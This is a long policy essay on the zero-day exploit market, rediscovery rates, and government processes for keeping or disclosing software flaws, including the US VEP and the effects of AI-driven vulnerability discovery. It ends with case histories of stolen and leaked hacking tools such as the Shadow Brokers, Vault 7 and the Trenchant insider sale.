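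Brokers say they screen their buyers. Netragard's Adriel Desautels told eWeek that broad export controls on exploits would take them away from legitimate researchers without affecting criminals. He may be right about badly drafted rules, but his own firm's conduct weakens the case for self-regulation. Netragard supposedly sold only to American buyers, yet in March 2015 Desautels wrote to Hacking Team that the firm had been "quietly changing" its policies and working more with international buyers.

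The main criticism of the trade is that it rewards researchers for keeping flaws secret. When researchers mostly wanted recognition, they had to disclose a flaw to get it, and software makers then fixed it. Schneier, in *The Vulnerabilities Market and the Future of Security*, argues that the new market has changed these incentives and left everyone worse off. In a 2012 speech reported by Cluley (2012) in *Google and Microsoft can’t outbid the US govt*, the privacy researcher Christopher Soghoian said that software makers will never win a bidding war with the NSA.

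Soghoian was probably right about any single flaw, but makers don't have to outbid other buyers every time, since one fix can break a whole exploit chain. Apple's $2 million reward suggests that makers can compete for at least some researchers. Their disadvantage is that they pay for a flaw only once, while a researcher can sell an exploit to several customers. In 2007, the independent reward programmes to which Toropov had reported flaws were paying roughly $2,000 to $10,000 per flaw. Hacking Team alone paid him about four times the top of that range for a Flash exploit.

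## How likely it is that someone else finds the same flaw

A government that buys an exclusive exploit from an honest seller can still lose its exclusivity through rediscovery, when someone else independently finds the same flaw. This happened with Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, a free encryption library that supported as much as two thirds of web traffic in 2014. The flaw had been in the code for years when Neel Mehta of Google and Codenomicon, a Finnish security company, found it within days of each other, as Herr, Schneier and Morris recount in *Taking Stock* (2017). The premise that a buyer can keep an exploit exclusive depends on such coincidences being rare.

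### "Nobody but us"

American intelligence agencies use the phrase "nobody but us", or NOBUS, for a weakness that they think only they can exploit. A flaw might qualify because nobody else knows about it, or because others know about it but lack the means to use it. Michael Hayden, a former director of the NSA, gave the example of an encryption weakness that takes acres of supercomputers to exploit.

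Few of the flaws that brokers sell take a lot of computing power to exploit. Writing an exploit for a phone or browser takes skill and patience, and Ablon found that one group of professional developers needed a median of 22 days to turn a flaw into a working exploit. Herr and colleagues point out that an intelligence agency can probably combine several weak flaws into one working attack, while less capable groups may have to wait for a flaw they can use immediately. This difference in skill gives an agency some protection from ordinary criminals who find the same flaw, but very little from another large state.

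The main studies of rediscovery count how often someone else found the same flaw, whether or not that person could have exploited it.

### RAND's private exploits

Intelligence agencies don't publish lists of their zero-days, so Ablon and Andy Bogart, a colleague at RAND, instead obtained records of 207 exploits, dating from 2002 to 2016, from a private group of exploit developers they call BUSBY. They checked what had happened to each underlying flaw. Other people had found and disclosed 75 of them. BUSBY had published eight itself, and 21 had disappeared from current versions when programmers changed the code for other reasons. Another 79 were still secret, including 13 in products that no longer receive patches. The status of the remaining 24 was unclear.

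For 127 of the exploits, the records were good enough to estimate how long the flaw stayed secret. The estimated mean was 6.9 years from BUSBY's discovery to public disclosure. A quarter of the flaws became public within about a year and a half, while another quarter stayed secret for more than nine and a half years. Many were still secret when the study ended, so the researchers had to extrapolate, and they put the true mean between 5.4 and 8.8 years.

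They also treated the collection as a stockpile whose owner regularly throws out anything that has become public. Other people found and disclosed about 5.7% of the stock in the median year and 0.87% in the median 90-day period.

Ablon and Bogart found no reliable way for an agency to pick out the flaws that are likely to stay secret and keep only those. Neither the type of flaw nor the platform made a statistically significant difference, and flaws in open-source and closed-source code lasted about equally long, though the sample was too small to rule out real differences. Nine of the exploits relied on flaws that BUSBY had bought from outsiders, and seven of those became public, after slightly less than a year and a half on average. Nine is a very small sample, but the result fits a market in which sellers can resell the same flaw.

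The data also leave out an estimated 20 to 30 recent exploits because of current operations. Some of the 75 disclosures may not have been independent discoveries, since a target could have caught a customer using the exploit and reported it. The developers Ablon interviewed didn't think this had happened to their exploits, but they don't learn how customers use them.

### Public bug reports

Herr and colleagues used software makers' records of reported flaws. They collected 2,679 mostly serious flaws in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android phone system and OpenSSL, and counted how many of them at least two separate parties had reported.

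Their first version, in July 2017, put the rediscovery rate at 15 to 20% a year. After feedback from reviewers, they rechecked the Chrome and Firefox records and found mistakes. Google's automated testing system had generated some of the Chrome duplicates, and in other cases one person had reported the same flaw more than once. The October revision lowered the overall rate to 12.7%, with 10.8% for Chrome, 14.0% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. OpenSSL had only two duplicates among 57 flaws, but its records are so patchy that Heartbleed isn't counted as a duplicate. Even the revised overall rate is higher than the 1 to 9% that earlier researchers had reported.

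In the revision, Herr and colleagues also dropped their July suggestion that rediscovery of flaws held by the American government might account for up to a third of all zero-days detected in use each year. They had reached that figure by combining their rates with an outside estimate of the NSA's stockpile. They removed it because no public research shows how government-held flaws differ from the ones in their data.

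The 12.7% figure covers only duplicates reported between the first report and the patch, because few people bother to report a flaw after it is patched. It isn't a yearly rate, since that window may be as short as a week for some open-source projects. More than 60% of rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within the first month. If the flaws had stayed unpatched for a whole year, more people might have reported them. But the quick duplicates may have come from people who happened to be searching the same code at the same time, and then the early pace wouldn't have continued.

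### Why the results differ

The two studies differ most over short periods. RAND's rediscovery rate for 90 days was below 1%, while the other study's three-month rates were 9.5% for Chrome and 20.2% for Android.

Much of this difference probably comes from the kind of flaw each study counted. A bug report can describe anything the maker considers serious, whether or not anyone could build a reliable attack on it. BUSBY's collection contained only flaws that its developers had turned into exploits. Ablon suggests that private developers may look for different flaws, and use different methods, from people who report flaws. Automated testing often finds different flaws from those a person finds by reading the code, as the WebP flaw showed. There is also some evidence that people rediscover the worst flaws less often. Bugcrowd, a company that runs reward programmes, told Herr and colleagues that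 16.9% of its most severe flaws had duplicates, compared with 28.1% in the next category down.

The studies also measured different things. Herr and colleagues measured how often any two people report the same flaw. Ablon and Bogart looked at how often outsiders find flaws that one skilled group already has, which is closer to a government's situation.

Matt Tait, a former security specialist at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, welcomed the RAND study for bringing data to a debate that had relied mostly on anecdotes, according to Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*. Herr and colleagues objected that the sample was small, about nine usable flaws a year, and that outsiders couldn't check it because the data are secret. Their own Android figures are also hard to check, though less so, because a Google employee compiled them partly from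 an internal system that the researchers couldn't see.

People also disagree about what a low rate would mean. Flaws could be so plentiful that two searchers seldom find the same one. Patching a flaw would then do little good, because an attacker could find another. Or flaws could be few but very hard to find, and each patch would remove something an attacker couldn't easily replace. Ablon cites Schneier for the view that flaws are plentiful, and the security specialist Dan Geer for the view that they are scarce enough for the American government to buy up the market. A low rate makes keeping a flaw secret look safer in both cases, but it makes disclosure nearly pointless only if flaws are plentiful.

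### Finders who stay silent

Neither study can detect a second finder who tells nobody. Herr and colleagues needed two reports to count a duplicate, and Ablon and Bogart needed a public disclosure. If BUSBY and a Russian intelligence agency had both held the same flaw for ten years, the flaw would appear in the RAND data as a secret that had lasted ten years.

Rediscovery is more dangerous when the finder stays silent. When a researcher rediscovers a government's zero-day and reports it, the government loses an exploit and the public gets a patch. The exclusivity premise is supposed to rule out harm from criminals and hostile states, who have no reason to report what they find. The published rates therefore measure mostly harmless rediscovery and are used as a proxy for the harmful kind. The true total must be at least as high as the rate of reported finds, but nobody knows how much higher.

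In 2016 and 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked NSA tools, which provide a small check on how often someone else finds the same flaw. Herr and colleagues note that of five serious flaws in the leak, someone had already found one being used in attacks, and the software's maker had patched it. They advise treating this 20% sceptically, because nobody knows what share of the NSA's stock the leak represented. It also isn't a yearly rate, since the NSA could have held the flaws for any length of time.

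### From a yearly rate to a risk

Suppose that other people have a chance *p* of finding a particular flaw in any one year. The chance that they miss it for a year is 1 − *p*, and the chance that they miss it for *t* years in a row is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *t* times. The chance of at least one rediscovery within *t* years is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*t*

At RAND's rediscovery rate of 5.7% a year, a flaw that a government keeps secret for five years has a 25% chance of being found by someone else. At 15% a year the chance is 56%, and at 50% it is 97%.

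The 25% is probably too low even for BUSBY's exploits. RAND's survival estimates show that half of the flaws became public within about five years. If the yearly risk were constant, a mean life of 6.9 years would put it at about 13.5%, more than double the headline rate of 5.7%. The two results probably disagree partly because 5.7% is a median, which isn't affected by how bad the worst years were. The yearly calculation also seems to keep flaws of unknown status in the stock, while the life expectancy leaves them out. For a government that expects to hold a flaw for years, the life expectancy is the better guide, and it brings RAND's result close to the revised figure from public bug reports.

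| Yearly chance per flaw | Basis | Chance of rediscovery within five years | Expected rediscoveries per year in a stock of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | Ablon, median year | 25% | 3 |
| 12.7% | Herr and colleagues, revised | 49% | 6 |
| 13.5% | Ablon, implied by the mean life | 52% | 7 |
| 15% | Herr and colleagues, low end of the July version | 56% | 7 or 8 |
| 50% | Hypothetical | 97% | 25 |

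Each flaw in a stockpile will probably stay secret for a year, but if the stockpile is large, other people are almost certain to find at least one. With 50 flaws and a 5.7% chance of discovery for each, the chance that all of them stay secret for a year is 0.943⁵⁰, or about 5%, which leaves a 95% chance that other people find at least one. Over 90 days, at RAND's 0.87% per flaw, that chance is about 35%.

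These calculations assume that finding one flaw doesn't make it easier to find another, which isn't quite true because people can use a published flaw to decide where to look. Herr and colleagues give the example of Microsoft's malware scanner, where two researchers published a series of flaws in 2017 and gave others reason to search for more. If discoveries come in clusters, a stockpile has more years with no losses and more years with several. The expected number of losses stays the same, but the chance of at least one falls somewhat below 95%.

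The five-year figures also assume that the risk stays constant. If some flaws are much easier to find than others, people will find the easy ones early and the remaining ones will be harder to find, so the formula overstates the long-term risk. RAND's data show a fairly steep drop in the early years, although the researchers thought a constant risk fitted well enough.

### What AI has changed

The data in both studies end by 2017, when finding a flaw like the one in WebP still took a person patiently reading code. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (September 2026) shows how quickly discovery has sped up since. Software makers and researchers disclosed 5,045 flaws in January 2026 and 10,740 in August, according to Mascellino's summary, *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026).

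A count of disclosed flaws doesn't show how many people found each one, so it can't be converted directly into a rediscovery rate, but it does allow a rough calculation. If people search the same software twice as hard, a flaw kept secret for five years faces as much searching as it once would have in ten. At RAND's rediscovery rate of 5.7% a year, the chance that someone else finds it in those five years would rise from 25% to 44%.

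The extra searching isn't spread evenly, though. More than 1,500 of the flaws disclosed in 2026 were in AI-related software, much of which is new. Google also thinks that researchers mostly point AI agents at critical infrastructure. A flaw in an obscure program may be only slightly more likely to be rediscovered than it was in 2017, but a flaw in a widely used product, the kind governments tend to want, is probably much more likely to be.

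AI may also make it more likely that different people find the same flaws. Herr and colleagues counted two parties finding a flaw with the same testing tool as rediscovery, because attackers can also use a widely available tool. Many people now search for flaws with the same few AI models. A model's results vary from run to run, which should reduce the overlap, but two people who give the same model the same code are less independent than two experts with their own habits.

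The low RAND rate may also have depended on private developers reading code closely while others relied on automated tests. AI is removing that difference, because models can read code too. In May 2026, Google reported a zero-day that criminals had developed with AI. According to The Next Web, it was a logic error of a kind that conventional scanners miss. The group had been planning to use it for mass attacks, and the 2017 studies could not count finders like this, who keep a flaw secret.

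So far, the attack figures have risen less than the disclosure figures. Google counted an average of 18 exploited flaws a month in 2026, up from 10.5 in 2025, but attributed most of the increase to attackers exploiting already public flaws faster. Zero-days rose only from eight to 11 a month, though there were 22 in August, which could be the start of a trend or one bad month. In the first half of 2026, attackers exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws found with AI, about the same proportion as for other flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*.

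These figures are more reassuring about mass exploitation than about exclusivity. *Demystifying AI Exploits* (Czarniak, 2026) cites an average time to exploitation of minus seven days, meaning that attackers first use a flaw, on average, a week before its patch exists. A few long-running secret attacks could account for much of that average, but it still shows that attackers often know about a flaw before it is patched.

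Many findings are also hidden from the public. Anthropic reported more than 23,000 from Project Glasswing, in which selected organisations search for flaws with its restricted model Claude Mythos Preview. Only 126 had led to entries in the public catalogue of flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Some of the rest may be duplicates or trivial, but any of them could match a flaw in a government's stockpile. Chrome's bug records, the largest source in the 2017 study, would be an obvious way to measure the new rate of overlap, but Google did not answer SecurityWeek's questions about how many Chrome flaws AI had found.

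For popular software, the old rates are now better treated as minimums than as estimates, and 5.7% was doubtful as a long-term figure even in 2017. It is still reasonable to expect that nobody else will find a particular well-hidden flaw within a few months, but not that a government's stockpile will stay exclusive for years. An agency could measure its own rate by counting how many of its retained flaws other people have reported since AI-assisted searching became common.

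## How governments decide whether to keep or disclose a flaw

The argument for closed capability also depends on a government doing more good than harm when it keeps a flaw secret. American agencies are supposed to check this for each flaw through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), where an "equity" is an agency's stake in the decision.

The government created the VEP in 2010 and kept it classified until 2014. That year Bloomberg News reported that the NSA had known about Heartbleed for at least two years. The intelligence agencies denied it and revealed that they had a process favouring disclosure, according to Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*. In practice the process had barely operated. Michael Daniel, President Obama's cybersecurity adviser, said that between 2010 and 2013 only the NSA reviewed its flaws, and did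 so internally.

### From submission to yearly review

The current U.S. rules come from the *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), usually known as the VEP charter. Disclosure is the default, and agencies may keep a flaw secret only if they can show an overriding need to use it for intelligence, policing or national security.

An agency that discovers a zero-day sends the VEP's secretariat a description of the flaw, a list of affected products and a recommendation to disclose the flaw or keep it. The NSA runs the secretariat, and the charter requires it to be neutral in that role even though it is also the government's main hacking agency. The secretariat has one business day to notify the other agencies, which then have five business days to say whether they have a stake and whether they agree with the recommendation. If they disagree, specialists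 from the agencies concerned have seven business days to look for a compromise.

The case then goes to the Equities Review Board, which normally meets once a month and has members from ten departments and agencies. The Defense Department (which includes the NSA), the CIA, the Justice Department (which includes the FBI) and the Director of National Intelligence all have uses for exploits. The Treasury, Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security departments look after industries and networks that unpatched flaws endanger, although Homeland Security also includes the Secret Service, which investigates crimes. The State Department and the White House budget office hold the other two seats, and no member represents software makers or the public.

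The board considers how common the product is, how much people rely on it and how severe the flaw is. An annex to the charter adds questions, including whether others are likely to find the flaw, whether users would install a patch, and whether agencies could get the same intelligence another way. The annex doesn't assign weights to the answers. Katie Moussouris, a disclosure specialist who used to work at Microsoft, told Zero Day that even Microsoft finds the risk hard to judge, because it can't see where other companies have built its code into medical devices or bank machines.

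Board members try to reach consensus and vote if they can't. An agency that loses the vote has five business days to appeal to the National Security Council, the president's forum for security policy. An appeal against a vote to disclose suspends disclosure until the dispute is settled, so delay favours the agencies that want to keep the flaw.

If the board decides to disclose a flaw, the agency that submitted it should tell the maker within seven business days where possible. If the board decides to keep the flaw, it reconsiders every year until the flaw is disclosed, public or otherwise harmless. An agency that sees someone else exploiting the flaw must report this immediately, and a new discussion starts by the next business day. The board can also choose a middle option, such as limiting how agencies use the flaw, or telling selected organisations how to protect themselves without telling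 them what the flaw is.

### Flaws the board never reviews

The charter exempts some flaws because of partner agreements or sensitive operations. A classified annex contains the details. Agencies report exempt flaws to the board's chair and tell the other members only how many there are.

Flaws bought under a non-disclosure agreement can escape review in this way. Zero Day notes that a seller would want such an agreement if it hoped to sell the flaw to other customers too. So the exemption covers the purchased flaws that are least likely to stay exclusive, and the contract gives the agency a reason not to report them.

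The FBI avoided review another way after it paid to get into the San Bernardino gunman's iPhone. It said it had nothing to submit because it had not bought the rights to the technical details. Jason Healey, a Columbia University researcher who has studied the VEP closely and twice worked on cyber policy in the White House, concluded in *The U.S. Government and Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* that the FBI should have told Apple about the flaw.

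### The published numbers

In late 2015 the NSA said it disclosed 91% of the flaws it found. According to HotHardware's *NSA Claims It Discloses 91 Percent of Security Vulnerabilities Found*, makers had fixed some of the other 9% before the agency notified them, and the agency withheld the rest for national security.

Current and former officials said the NSA often used flaws in its own attacks before disclosing them (The Japan Times, 2015). A flaw that the agency exploited for three years and then reported would still count as disclosed. The percentage also counts all flaws equally, so the undisclosed 9% could include most of the valuable ones. Still, the NSA does sometimes disclose a useful flaw. In January 2020 it told Microsoft about a severe Windows flaw, CVE-2020-0601, and OODA Loop's *Flaws in the U.S. Vulnerabilities Equities Process* described the praise the agency received for apparently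 putting defence first.

The government first published actual counts in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*. Agencies disclosed 39 flaws in the year to September 2023. Of these, 29 were new, and the board had kept the other ten in earlier years. The appendix doesn't give the number kept, the number exempted or how long agencies had held those ten.

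It also doesn't give the number of disclosed flaws that makers later patched. The law requires that number, but the intelligence agencies don't collect it, even though the charter expects the agency that discloses a flaw to follow up with the maker. Without it, the agencies can't know how much good their disclosures do. The law calls for these public appendices going back to 2018, but in early 2025, when Zero Day wrote about the 2023 one, the government had released no others.

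The figures allow a rough check of the 91% claim. If the 29 new disclosures were 91% of the new flaws reviewed in 2023, the board reviewed about 32 and kept three. But it also released ten older flaws that year, more than it would keep in three years at that rate. It may have released an unusual number of older flaws in 2023, or it may normally keep more than three a year.

Healey estimated the size of the stockpile in 2016, using interviews, public documents and budget information. He had expected hundreds of flaws but concluded, with moderate confidence, that the NSA held dozens (Fortune, 2016). He also thought the agency was adding fewer than ten a year, according to IBTimes UK.

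His estimate fits the 2023 figures reasonably well, but the budget evidence is ambiguous. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, showed that the NSA set aside about $25 million to buy flaws in 2013. That would pay for 25 exploits at $1 million each, or more than 300 at the highest price Hacking Team paid. His estimate is also ten years old and covers only the NSA, not any flaws the FBI or CIA holds separately.

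### A rule for deciding

The charter's considerations can be reduced to a simple yearly test. Disclose the flaw if

(*r* × *A*) + (*k* × *B*) > *G*

Here *r* is the chance that someone hostile finds the flaw independently during the year, and *A* is the loss that would follow. *k* is the chance that the government's own exploit leaks, and *B* is the loss from a leak. *G* is the value of a year's intelligence from the flaw. *A* and *B* should include only losses that an earlier patch would have prevented.

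The figures in this table are invented. In the starting case *r* is 6%, *A* is $100 million, *k* is 1% and *B* is $1 billion.

| Case | Expected loss from rediscovery | Expected loss from leaks | Yearly gain | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $6 million | $10 million | $20 million | Keep |
| Rediscovery twice as likely | $12 million | $10 million | $20 million | Disclose |
| Leak does $5 billion of damage | $6 million | $50 million | $20 million | Disclose |
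| Leak does $100 million of damage | $6 million | $1 million | $20 million | Keep |
| Smaller leak damage, rediscovery twice as likely | $12 million | $1 million | $20 million | Keep |

Doubling the rediscovery rate changes the decision only when the two sides are already close. Going from the lowest yearly rate in the previous section, 5.7%, to the highest, 13.5%, would raise the expected loss by about $8 million. Damage from a leak varies far more. A leaked exploit for an obscure industrial device might do $10 million of damage, while one for Windows might do $10 billion, which would raise the expected loss from $100,000 to $100 million. The damage estimate therefore usually has the largest effect on the expected loss. The attacks that followed the leak of EternalBlue, an NSA exploit for Windows, showed that damage can reach billions when a product is widely used.

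The value of the intelligence is just as uncertain, and an agency that wants to use a flaw can justify keeping almost any flaw by raising its estimate of *G*. But under the rule, the agency must at least commit to a number. To keep the flaw in the $5 billion case, it would have to argue that a year's access was worth more than $56 million and that no other source could provide the same intelligence for less.

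Assessing flaws one at a time also understates the harm from a leak, because one theft can expose every exploit stored in the same place. Vendors then have to write many patches at once and users have to install them all, so each flaw is likely to do more damage than it would have if leaked alone.

Disclosure can also do harm, because attackers can study the patch. Silvanovich (2026) writes in *Policy and Disclosure*, for Google's Project Zero, that AI has made this so quick that defenders can reasonably assume no delay between patch and exploitation. People who patch late may therefore be harmed because the government told the maker about the flaw. But most flaws become public eventually, so keeping one secret usually only postpones that harm, which weakens the argument for silence.

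Robert Axelrod and Rumen Iliev published a formal model of a related choice in *Timing of Cyber Conflict* (2014). Their holder of an exploit never considers disclosure and only decides when to use it. Each period brings an opportunity worth a certain amount, and the holder acts if this "stake" is above a threshold. The exploit's value to its holder, *V*, is

*V* = *q*(*s* + *wSV*) + (1 − *q*)*wPV*

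The chance that the stake passes the threshold is *q*, and *s* is the average stake when it does. The exploit's stealth, *S*, is the chance that it survives being used, and its persistence, *P*, is the chance that it survives a period without use. The discount factor *w* is a little below one because future gains count for slightly less than present ones. The best threshold is the one that gives the highest *V*.

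As an invented example, suppose the stake equals the roll of a die, *w* is 0.9 and the exploit has a 20% chance of surviving use. If it has a 95% chance of surviving a period unused, the holder should wait for a roll of four or higher before using it. If that chance falls to 50%, the holder should use it on a roll of two or higher.

More rediscovery lowers persistence. Under the disclosure rule, that is a reason to tell the maker, but in Axelrod and Iliev's model it is a reason to use the exploit sooner and on less important targets. They differ because Axelrod and Iliev's model has no term for the public's loss. It therefore matters who sits on the board, since an agency that thinks mainly of its own mission would behave much as officials said the NSA did, using a flaw while it works and reporting it later.

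### Britain and China

Britain published its own, simpler process in 2018. Intelligence officials dominate it. A technical panel from the intelligence agencies reviews each flaw and refers the cases it can't settle to an Equity Board at GCHQ. Disclosure is the default, and at least once a year officials review each decision to keep a flaw. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre, which defends British networks, chairs the committee that oversees the process. But the centre is part of GCHQ, so the main advocate for defence works for the agency that does the hacking. Britain exempts some flaws from the process, including those in products that their makers no longer support and those that allies have already reviewed and shared.

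The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge, provides an outside check on the British process by overseeing how GCHQ applies it. The American board includes more departments with reasons to favour disclosure, but the charter gives no one outside the executive a comparable role.

Since September 2021, China has required companies that make network products to report flaws to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of learning about them. Researchers may not normally publish details before a patch is ready or give them to foreign organisations other than the maker. Atlantic Council researchers found in 2023 that the ministry's reporting system shares flaws with a body run by the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian spy agency. In December 2021 the industry ministry punished Alibaba's cloud business by suspending a partnership with it, because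 one of its engineers had found Log4Shell, a severe flaw in a widely used logging program, and told the program's developers but not the ministry.

Under the Chinese rule, the maker already knows about these flaws and can patch them, so the state has a few days or weeks in which it knows about many flaws and most users have no fix. The VEP lets American agencies keep a smaller number of flaws for years without the maker knowing. The Chinese rule is probably worse for users in the weeks before a patch, but the VEP is worse for them when an agency keeps a flaw for five years. Flaws are also harder to keep secret under the Chinese rule, because the finder, the maker and at least one ministry all know about each one.

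### When AI finds the flaws

In *After the Flood*, Healey and Daniel (2026) argue that the United States has to move beyond the VEP because AI is about to produce a flood of flaws. Daniel helped run the process in the White House, so he hasn't always opposed it.

A board that meets monthly can handle a few dozen flaws a year. Silvanovich reports that Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year. She also reports that the parts of its disclosure policy that need case-by-case negotiation are becoming unmanageable. If American agencies found only ten times as many flaws as in 2023, the board would have to approve about 290 new disclosures a year, as well as handle the flaws it kept and a growing list of yearly reviews. AI has made rediscovery more likely, so a year is too long to wait before reconsidering a flaw in popular software.

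AI also reduces the value of keeping any one flaw, because an agency that can find a replacement in days loses little by disclosing it. *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past* (Healey, 2026) describes a hopeful outcome in which people have found and patched all the flaws, though only after years of widespread attacks. An agency that expects this should disclose its flaws in common products early, while makers can still handle them in an orderly way. But if AI keeps finding new flaws faster than makers can fix them, disclosing one more will protect people less than it used to.

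The VEP is a policy, and only the duty to report to Congress is set by law, so an administration can rewrite the rest. Healey told Zero Day that he could easily imagine the Trump administration changing the default from disclosing flaws to keeping them.

So far the administration's most visible response to the flood has been Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for reports of flaws. Mayer Brown (2026) reports that an executive order of June 2, 2026 told the Treasury to form it with the NSA, CISA and the national cyber director, and that the White House announced its launch on July 14. The White House (2026) said that Gold Eagle was already collecting and ranking reports from across industry and coordinating searches to avoid duplicated work. Participation is voluntary. Gold Eagle handles flaws that people want fixed, so it doesn't replace the VEP. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure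 policy, objected that the order sets no route for disclosing what AI models find.

Many specialists doubt that Gold Eagle can do much. Reports arrive through a system run by CERT/CC, and Moussouris told Cybersecurity Dive that CERT/CC doesn't have the money for enough analysts. Others objected to putting the Treasury in charge, or expected most researchers to keep reporting directly to makers. The main bottleneck also comes after flaws are found. In Luta Security's *Gold Eagle*, Moussouris points out that Anthropic's dashboard showed patches for only 97 of nearly 1,600 valid reports. She thinks Gold Eagle could still help if it checks reports, removes duplicates and sends fixes to everyone affected. The duplicates would also show how often different people now find the same flaw, which the VEP board needs to know.

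Her most serious worry is that a central store of unpatched flaws will attract thieves. Gold Eagle therefore adds a risk of leaks even for flaws that nobody meant to keep. The NSA is also involved, and the White House announcement doesn't mention any ban on using the reports for hacking before a patch is out. The VEP probably wouldn't provide one, since its charter exempts researchers' findings that are meant for quick disclosure. Without a clear ban, foreign companies have reason to suspect that Gold Eagle gives the NSA the same early look at flaws that China's rule gives Chinese spies.

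A government may still have good reason to keep some flaws secret. Rob Joyce, who ran the VEP from the White House in 2017, wanted to keep some for use against "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked" (quoted in National Cryptologic Foundation, 2017). Daniel had made a similar case in 2014, writing that disclosure can mean giving up crucial intelligence (Medill on the Hill, 2017). Sometimes that intelligence helps with defense, since an agency with access to a foreign hacking group's computers may learn about break-ins that the victims haven't noticed, and warn them. Disclosing one flaw also wouldn't stop rival states from using others.

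These arguments are strongest for a flaw in equipment that the target uses and the public mostly doesn't, kept for a few months while an operation lasts. They are much weaker for a flaw in Windows or the iPhone, because it exposes hundreds of millions of people and the agency has to guard its exploit for as long as it keeps the flaw secret.

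## How closed tools got out

Outside hackers can steal a closed exploit, and the holder's own staff can leak or sell it. Each use also gives others a chance to capture it, because the code has to run on somebody else's device. Closed tools have got out in all these ways, and nobody has established how some of the best-known ones did.

### Theft and publication

The Shadow Brokers, the group that leaked the NSA's tools, first appeared on August 13, 2016, when it posted a sample online and offered to auction the rest. The sample contained exploits for firewalls, the devices that filter traffic between a company's network and the internet. Its newest files dated from 2013, so someone had probably held them for about three years. One exploit used a flaw in Cisco firewalls that was still a zero-day, so Cisco had to start writing a patch when anyone could already download the exploit.

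In January 2017 the Shadow Brokers advertised a set of Windows tools. The NSA had used the flaw behind the EternalBlue exploit for years without reporting it, and Microsoft learned of it only after the theft, according to iVerify (2026), a phone-security company. Microsoft patched the flaw on March 14, and the Shadow Brokers released the exploit for free on April 14. Many users had not installed the patch by then, and the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks followed in May and June.

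Microsoft's patch could perhaps have come earlier. By August 2016 the NSA could see that someone had a collection of its tools, and the patch came seven months later. The date when the agency worked out that EternalBlue was in the collection isn't public. But an agency that can't tell which exploits it has lost has good reason to report the most dangerous ones immediately. American prosecutors have never publicly charged anyone with being a Shadow Broker. An NSA employee and a contractor went to prison for taking classified files home, but prosecutors accused neither of supplying the group.

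The CIA had a similar loss. On March 7, 2017, WikiLeaks began publishing files from the agency's hacking unit under the name Vault 7. Joshua Schulte, a programmer in the unit, had copied them in the spring of 2016, and in 2024 a judge sentenced him to 40 years in prison for this and other crimes. An internal CIA review found that staff had shared administrators' passwords and that the unit hadn't kept its most sensitive tools apart from the rest. The reviewers could only estimate that he took between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes.

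WikiLeaks held back most of the working code, so criminals got much less from Vault 7 than from the NSA leak. Cisco found a flaw in more than 300 models of its network switches by reading the Vault 7 documents. In late 2017 WikiLeaks also published the source code of Hive, a CIA system for controlling implants. About five years later, Chinese researchers found malware built from it.

Criminals reused Hacking Team's exploits much faster. The intruder published the company's files on July 5, 2015, and by July 7 the makers of several exploit kits had added one of its Flash exploits. An exploit kit is a package that checks each visitor's software and launches whichever exploit fits, and criminals rented them by the week or month. Adobe released a patch on July 8. The security company FireEye also caught two Chinese espionage groups using the exploit within days. Adobe had not known about the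 flaw before the leak, whereas Microsoft had released its patch a month before the Shadow Brokers published their exploits. Microsoft was able to do so because the group waited months to release its best material, which another thief might not have done.

### Sale by an insider

Peter Williams, who sold eight stolen exploits to a Russian broker, rose to be general manager of Trenchant, the hacking division of the American defence contractor L3Harris. Uren (2025), in *Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia*, traces his career from Australia's signals intelligence agency, where he worked from about 2007 to the mid-2010s, to one of the two firms that became Trenchant.

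Williams stole the eight components over three years, according to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. Trenchant meant to sell them only to the American government and selected allies. Williams sold them to Operation Zero, the broker that advertises to customers outside NATO, under several written contracts that provided for a first payment and then regular payments for support. Prosecutors valued the sales at up to $4 million, of which he apparently received about $1.3 million. On February 24, 2026, a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison.

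Williams admitted that the thefts cost his employer $35 million, about 27 times what he seems to have been paid. A foreign buyer that finds one willing insider can therefore get closed tools for a small fraction of their value. The support payments also suggest that the buyer, like a legitimate customer, expected help when an update broke something, which a thief who copied the files once couldn't provide.

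Trenchant noticed a leak. According to SecurityWeek, Williams blamed a developer of iPhone exploits for leaking Chrome browser exploits and fired him. Checks on staff are weakest against the person who runs them. The Justice Department hasn't said publicly which products the eight components targeted or whether anyone used them. One prosecutor said the components would have given Russia access to millions of devices, but that isn't evidence of an attack.

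### Capture in use

A target who notices an attack can keep a copy of the malicious file or record the network traffic that carried it. Skilled analysts can then rebuild the exploit for their own use.

In May 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a Chinese espionage group it calls Buckeye was using a version of an NSA implant by March 2016, thirteen months before the Shadow Brokers released it. Buckeye delivered the implant with its own tool, which used two Windows flaws. Microsoft fixed one in March 2017 and the other, which Symantec discovered while studying the tool, only in March 2019. Because the tool differed from the NSA's, Symantec thought Buckeye had probably observed an American attack and built its own version from the traffic, but it couldn't rule out a theft from a server or a leak by an insider. Buckeye was also one of the two groups that FireEye caught using Hacking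 Team's Flash exploit in 2015.

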